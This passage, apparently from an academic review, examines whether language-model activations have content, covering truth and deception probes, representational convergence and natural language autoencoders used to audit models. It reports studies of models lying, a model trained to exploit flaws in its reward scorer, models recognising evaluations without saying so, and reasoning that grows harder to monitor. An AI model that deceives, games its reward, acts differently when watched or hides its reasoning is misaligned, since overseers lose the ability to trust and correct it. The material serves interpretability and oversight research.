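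In the nearest existing experiment, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the activations that seemed to encode a city's latitude and longitude. Moving them away from the city's true position made two models much worse at naming its country, while moving them towards it helped only slightly. Williams argues that because the models had only been pre-trained, the researchers should have scored how probable the answers were as text, rather than whether they were true. Williams adds that they didn't test how much disturbing the match with word statistics would matter.

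Williams therefore claims only that models could represent the world in this way. If better fits to word pairs consistently helped more than better fits to the world, that would be evidence that the structures tested do not represent the world in this way. Testing for human beliefs would require a third arm in the proposed comparison, which would be difficult because the training text consists largely of people stating what they believe.

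### Agreement across theories, and meaning in the output

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model's activations refer to things in the world and can be true or false, because models meet the conditions of several leading theories of representation. For theories based on information, they cite successful probes. For theories based on structure, they cite research on "world models", internal models of a situation that help a system reason about it.

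This makes Goldstein and Levinstein's conclusion less vulnerable to the failure of any one theory. But probes can also find information in a network with random weights, so a successful probe is weak support. The theories might also agree that a state represents something but disagree about what it represents. For example, a state could represent the word "turquoise" according to a theory based on the strongest correlation, but the colour according to a theory based on structure. To challenge their conclusion, someone would have to show that models fail the conditions of most of these theories, for example because later layers don't use the information that probes find.

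Grindrod starts with what a model's words mean. "Warsaw" already refers to Warsaw in English, so an output containing it could be about the city even if no internal state is. Coelho Mollo and Millière instead derive the meaning of outputs from internal states. No finding about a model's activations would refute Grindrod's position. An argument against it would have to show that words have meaning only when their user has something that models lack, such as intentions. If Grindrod is right, a model's meaningful answers are not evidence that its activations mean anything.

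### Whether models converge on reality

Another argument compares models with each other. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different kinds of data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". If a network trained only on images and another trained only on text organize things in the same way, the obvious explanation is that the images and text come from the same world.

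In their main test, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images with the closest activations in a vision model. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the overlap reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The researchers leave open whether 0.16 is a strong or weak match.

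They also give a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Imagine a world of separate events, each of which produces one image and one sentence that no other event produces. A network learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. With ideal training, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b is

log [P(a|b)/P(a)] + a constant.

Skyrms used the same kind of log ratio for the content of a signal. If two events occur together four times as often as chance would predict, so do their images and the sentences that describe them. Both networks therefore learn the same similarities.

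Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof strictly holds only for one-to-one observations, and that an image can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Real captions aren't one-to-one, since one caption can fit many images.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they represent. On measures of overall geometry, unrelated activations score as more similar when each input is represented by more numbers. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match, so the extra comparisons can raise the reported score by chance.

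To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of images and captions, and found a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A raw score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if it is below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 falls to 0.2. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how strongly similarity still rose with the language model's ability:

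| Measure of similarity | Correlation with ability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (overall geometry) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (overall geometry) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They concluded that models are converging on which things are neighbours, but found little evidence of convergence in the overall geometry. They regard this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, not a refutation.

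Even the agreement about neighbours depends on the size of the collection. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the neighbours chosen by vision and language models had an overlap of 0.135 with 1,024 items and only 0.008 with 15 million. In a large collection, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. When the lists of neighbours grew with the collection, the overlap between images and text stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

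Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question both results. They show that correcting a maximum over many layers can itself remove a trend. In the LLaMA-1 models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, at the middle or end of the language models, the corrected trend kept its original direction, so they consider overall convergence an open question. They also attribute at least part of the drop in large collections to scale, because the ten nearest items among 15 million are much closer than the ten nearest among 1,024. Koepke and colleagues agree that their test becomes finer as the collection grows, but they hold "shared" to a stricter standard and think a shared representation would pass even the finer test.

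### Why similarity doesn't fix content

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity between models, however close, can't show what their states are about. Two identical horse detectors always agree, even when a cow sets them both off at dusk, but their agreement doesn't show whether they both mean "horse" or both mean "horse or cow at dusk".

Theories based on history lead to an even stronger conclusion. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a counterpart to Swampman, an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a trained one. The two would match on every measure of similarity, yet they hold that the untrained model's states represent nothing, because it lacks both information about the world and a history of selection. The claim about information is doubtful, since the untrained model's activations would vary with its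 inputs exactly as the trained model's do, which leaves its lack of history as the relevant difference.

Agreement between images and text still has some value as evidence. Quirks of English wording don't appear in photographs, so they can't explain why a language model and a vision model group things the same way. But people chose what to photograph and what to mention in captions, so the agreement might reflect human habits of attention as well as features of the world.

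*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that vectors from different kinds of data align, but considers the Platonic hypothesis unmotivated. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events, and the paper objects that representations can't converge on a distribution because a distribution isn't a representation. Huh and colleagues can answer that the models converge on a representation of the distribution, the one whose similarities match the log ratios. That makes the hypothesis coherent, but it still needs a theory of content to explain why those similarities are about events rather than the images or sentences.

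Landau and Keren suggest studying what a model's activations enable it to do and which later parts of the network use them. This might reveal contents that have no everyday name. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents could be partly or wholly "alien", because its training and its conditions for success differ so much from ours. Researchers who test only familiar labels could miss such contents, much as those who first used linear probes on Othello-GPT tested for black and white discs and missed "mine" and "theirs".

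## 2022–2026: Reading truth and sentences from activations

Some researchers train probes to find out whether a model treats a statement as true, and build tools that turn activations into English sentences. In both cases, they assume they know what the activations are about. Either method could help catch a model whose outputs conflict with its internal states, but only if the readings are correctly labelled.

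### Finding truth without labels

A probe trained on human labels may learn what people consider true, including their mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method turns each question into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". A probe p then gives each text a probability of being true. One answer must be right and the other wrong, so training minimizes

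[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving both texts 0.5. The researchers also subtract the average activation of each group of texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. On average, the probe answered 71% of questions correctly, while the models' own answers were correct 67% of the time.

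A probe can reach zero loss under this formula by tracking any yes-or-no feature h of a question, even one unrelated to truth, such as whether the question mentions a banana. It only has to give x⁺ the value h and x⁻ the value 1 − h. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). In their experiments, when they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to questions about film reviews, the method mostly learned which word they had added, not whether the review was positive. When the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, the method often learned Alice's opinion instead.

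### The trouble with "not"

Supervised probes had seemed more promising. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements about cities, animals, companies and other topics. The probes were 71% to 83% accurate on topics left out of training, depending on the model.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Supervised probes that worked on plain statements did much worse when "not" was added. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained the unsupervised method on statements paired with their negations. Its loss was low, as it should be for a probe that has found truth, but its accuracy was close to chance.

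Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler later offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found two directions, which can be called G and P. G separates true from false in all statements, while P does so in plain statements and reverses in negated ones. After subtracting the averages, the activations are roughly:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | G + P | −G − P |
| Negated | G − P | −G + P |

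A probe trained only on plain statements finds the direction G + P. It gives a true negated statement the score

(G − P) · (G + P) = |G|² − |P|²,

which is negative whenever P is longer than G. If the two directions are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 2, true plain statements score 5 and true negated ones score −3. The probe then gets every negated statement wrong. This may be what happened in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where Poulis and colleagues found just such a reversal. Training on both kinds of statement cancels P and leaves G, and a classifier built this way was 94% accurate on simple statements.

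### True, believed, likely or expected

A direction that handles negation could still track something other than truth. It might track what people believe, what they tend to write or what the user expects to hear. These usually go together, so researchers need statements that separate them:

| Statement | True | Widely believed | Often written | Expected by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
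| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| People use only a tenth of their brains | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| 17 × 19 = 313, after the user has suggested it | No | No | No | Yes |

This is the disjunction problem in practice. A probe trained only on statements like the first could have detected any of the four properties, or some combination of them.

There is fairly good evidence that truth probes don't just track how likely a statement is to be written. Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-2-70B tends to assign higher probability to false negated statements about cities than to true ones. A probe that classifies both plain and negated statements correctly therefore can't be relying only on the text's probability.

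*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) found directions in a model's activations that separated true from false answers on a benchmark of questions people often get wrong. Pushing the activations along these directions raised the model's truthfulness score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The directions therefore do more than track popular belief, but they might track what well-informed writers say, which also differs from popular belief on these questions.

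Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, in order to separate truth from what a model is about to say (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, 2023). Their best probe recovered 89% of the gap between its performance in truthful and untruthful contexts. The models evidently still had the right answers available when they gave wrong ones. But the probe may have detected what the model would say without "Bob" in the prompt, rather than the truth, because the two were always the same in this experiment.

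More recent work has looked for deception rather than truth. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using simple examples of honesty and dishonesty, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as a model hiding insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

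*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. The lies vary in why the model lies and in what the lie is about. Existing detectors systematically missed some types, especially lies that nobody could recognize from the transcript alone, where reading activations would be most useful. A probe that misses these lies may have learned only what deceptive text usually looks like.

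Another difficulty is that a model may have no view on a statement. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained probes with a third option, "neither true nor false", on 16 models. They found a separate signal for this option, and the signals for true and false weren't always exact opposites. A probe with only two options has to label a statement true or false even when the model has no view on it, so its output can look like an opinion that the model doesn't have.

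### When a reading counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four requirements in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which a state can meet to different degrees:

- **Accuracy:** the state should usually match the facts on subjects where the model could be expected to know them.
- **Coherence:** it should respect logic, for example by not rating a statement and its negation as both probable.
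- **Uniformity:** it should work in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it when producing its outputs.

The unsupervised method trains for a limited form of coherence, which is why the banana probe could do so well. The negation results were mainly failures of accuracy and uniformity. The best evidence that a model uses what a probe finds comes from interventions. When Marks and Tegmark moved the activations of false statements along the truth direction they had found, the model became more likely to label those statements true.

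These standards exclude many rivals, but a state that tracks expert opinion could meet all four, because expert opinion is mostly accurate, fairly coherent, available on many subjects and useful for predicting text. An accuracy test could distinguish this state from one that tracks truth, but only on questions where experts are wrong and researchers know the right answer. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements are therefore better at showing that a state works like a belief than at determining exactly what the belief is about.

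To count as used, a representation may also need to do more than affect the next word. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act. On their view, a model has beliefs only if its outputs are stable enough that goals best explain them. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they may meet this condition, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive.

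*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that only some of a model's internal representations are available for verbal report and flexible reasoning, while a much larger amount of its processing is automatic. A truth direction that affected only the automatic processing would be a weaker candidate for belief.

### From activations to sentences

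A probe can detect only the properties labeled in its training data, whereas translating an activation into sentences could reveal properties that nobody thought to look for. In *Patchscopes* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues did this translation without training. They copied an activation into a second prompt, which listed a few names with short descriptions and ended in a placeholder. The model then continued the pattern by describing whatever the copied activation represented.

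In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a decoder model to answer questions about another model's activations. They gave the other model an instruction, such as to talk about quantum mechanics, and recorded its activations in the conversation that followed. The right answers came from the instruction, so they could score the decoder by how often it was correct.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, December 2025) extended this approach to more kinds of training data, including recovering nearby text from an activation. An oracle can answer questions it was not trained on, but the question itself can cause a wrong answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording the question changed the oracles' scores by up to 10%. One oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a request to bypass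 electronic locks.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main method, the natural language autoencoder, is the tool Anthropic used to audit Claude, and it needs neither questions nor known answers. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text z of up to about 500 tokens, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation AR(z). Training minimizes the average squared distance between h and AR(z), and the usual score is

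fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Before this training, both copies learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote after reading passages of text. Each summary describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. That stage alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

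### What a good reconstruction measures

A high score shows that the text preserves information about the activation. For a single normally distributed number, explaining 75% of the variance requires at least ½ log₂(1/0.25) = 1 bit. The text can carry this bit in any words the reconstructor can decode.

Suppose the verbalizer swapped two of its texts, writing "plans to rhyme with rabbit" where it now writes "Korean court history" and vice versa. If the reconstructor made the same swap, it would produce the same activations and the score would not change. For the horse detector, a reconstructor could recover R's two states perfectly from "There is a horse" and "The field is empty", from "There is a horse or a cow at dusk" and "The field is empty", or from "Tuesday" and "Wednesday".

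Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same distinction in the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A text can identify an activation without describing it correctly, much as a shelf number identifies a library book. They contrast this with an experiment in which a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced an internal feature they had labelled "Texas" with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". That experiment could have shown that the label was wrong. The reconstructor is a weaker check because it is trained alongside the verbalizer and can adapt to the verbalizer's mistakes.

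### Private codes and borrowed words

The verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs without the initial summaries, the texts became garbled while the score kept rising. The summaries and a penalty for drifting from their style now keep the texts readable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for subtler codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French before reconstruction. These changes lowered the score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow as training went on. Shortening the texts to two or three sentences lowered the score substantially, but shortening also removes information.

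These results make a code based on exact wording unlikely. They don't exclude the possibility that the text consistently means something other than what it says, because "plans to rhyme with rabbit" would survive translation into French even if it stood for Korean history. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides some evidence against an arbitrary mismatch, using word analogies to show that the mapping from activations to language has compositional structure, which a random assignment of meanings wouldn't have.

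Copying the input is a more ordinary way to get a high score. The texts sometimes quote the input word for word, although the length limit prevents them from repeating all of it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) point out that either a verbatim copy of the input or a faithful description of the model's thoughts would satisfy the training objective. A text could therefore score well without describing what the model is doing with the words it has read.

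Bazzani and Mossing also show that the reconstruction score can improve while the texts become less useful. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Qwen3-8B and tested whether the texts mentioned a plausible method for a maths problem the model had solved without writing out its reasoning. They also tested whether the texts indicated the historical period of a passage from a book. Results on both tests improved over the first 100 rounds of training and then declined, even as reconstruction continued to improve.

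### Guesses by the translator

A translator can also add things that weren't in the activation. Given a passage about Korean history, one translator's output named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims were common and that training didn't reduce them much. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for identifying individual errors.

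Bazzani and Mossing added 50 rounds of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. This substantially improved accuracy on claims that could be checked against the input, but using the reward throughout training made the texts vague. Claims about what the model is planning can't be checked in a similar way, so *How robust are natural language autoencoders* avoids calling even an implausible text "false". A model reading a recipe might conceivably be processing something about dogs.

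Researchers gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 invented documents about an Oxford study of supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, then trained it to exploit those flaws. Auditing agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause of this behavior without access to the training data. The autoencoder's output sometimes named the Oxford study.

But the verbalizer was a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study. It might have read the study from the activation, or matched a familiar pattern and produced the name from its weights. Either would help an auditor, but only the first would show that the activation was about the study. A verbalizer made from the original Haiku, which wasn't trained on the documents, would be a useful comparison. This may be feasible, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences* found that autoencoders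 work with little loss on lightly fine-tuned versions of a model.

Another experiment shows that the texts can reveal information the model doesn't readily report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of 32 wordings of the question, the model did better when given texts a trained verbalizer had produced from a few of its own activations than when given the document. The information was therefore available in the activations, at least to the verbalizer. As with a powerful probe, the verbalizer may have done some of the work of extracting it.

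The results were less encouraging for questions about causes. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the correct answer, then put the mark beside a wrong one. They used the texts to judge whether the mark had caused the model's error, which they could check by removing the mark. Neither longer training nor better autoencoders improved these judgements much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

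### Reading "this is a test"

The same doubts apply to the finding that Claude sometimes "believed" it was being evaluated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took texts from 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as aware if any of the texts referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware. On seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test in its output. The method also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

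They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same each time, though some differences were too small to be meaningful. Steering the model's activations towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the measure in the expected direction.

Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that tracks artificial prompts or benchmark format would change in the same way. This is a strong objection to the comparisons between real and test prompts. The steering result is harder to explain by format, because the steering vector came from comparing a prompt that stated the model was being tested with a similar prompt that didn't. However, the result may show only that the verbalizer can recognize a direction for the topic of testing, which a model can represent without believing that it is being tested.

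A better experiment would distinguish between the rival readings, as the negated statements did for truth. Researchers could compare real requests that look like benchmarks with tests that look like ordinary requests but contain a clear clue that they are tests. If the texts depended on the clue rather than the format, "this is a test" would be a more convincing reading.

### From content to attitudes

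Even a correct sentence read from a system's activations would leave out the system's attitude toward what the sentence says. Believing that it will rain, wanting it to rain and imagining that it will rain all have the same content. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls such states propositional attitudes and proposes "thought logging" as a research goal. A thought logger would record an AI system's attitudes over time, including what it believes, what it is trying to do and how probable it thinks various things are.

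A thought logger would have to identify the whole proposition, the attitude and its strength, not just list the active concepts. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge might be active whether a model judges that the bridge is red or is asked to pretend that it is blue. Chalmers reviews probes, sparse autoencoders and models' written reasoning, and finds that each provides only part of what a thought logger needs. Theories of content can help identify the proposition, but identifying the attitude requires knowing what role a state plays in the rest of the system.

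Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude a prompt that asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and Claude usually gave an even one. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the verbalizer's text and used the difference to edit the activations, which made odd answers much more common. They interpret this as evidence of a belief about the reward, but Šekrst and Geld think the state could also be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a certain output.

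Changing the model's goal could help show whether the state is a belief that even numbers earn a reward or a simple disposition to produce even numbers. If it is a belief, a model trying to earn as little as possible should choose odd numbers. A disposition would favor even numbers whatever the goal. A representation of the instructions might behave like the belief in this test, so separating those two would take further experiments, such as giving the model instructions it has reason to think are false.

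Developers are using these tools before anyone has settled such questions, partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey believes this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations directly. Bazzani and Mossing say natural language autoencoders are already common in pre-release audits.

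If certain descriptions read from a model's activations tend to appear when it misbehaves, people can use them to choose which transcripts to examine, even if the descriptions are partly wrong. An investigator who reports that a model "knew" it was breaking a rule also needs evidence about how the described state affects the model's behaviour.
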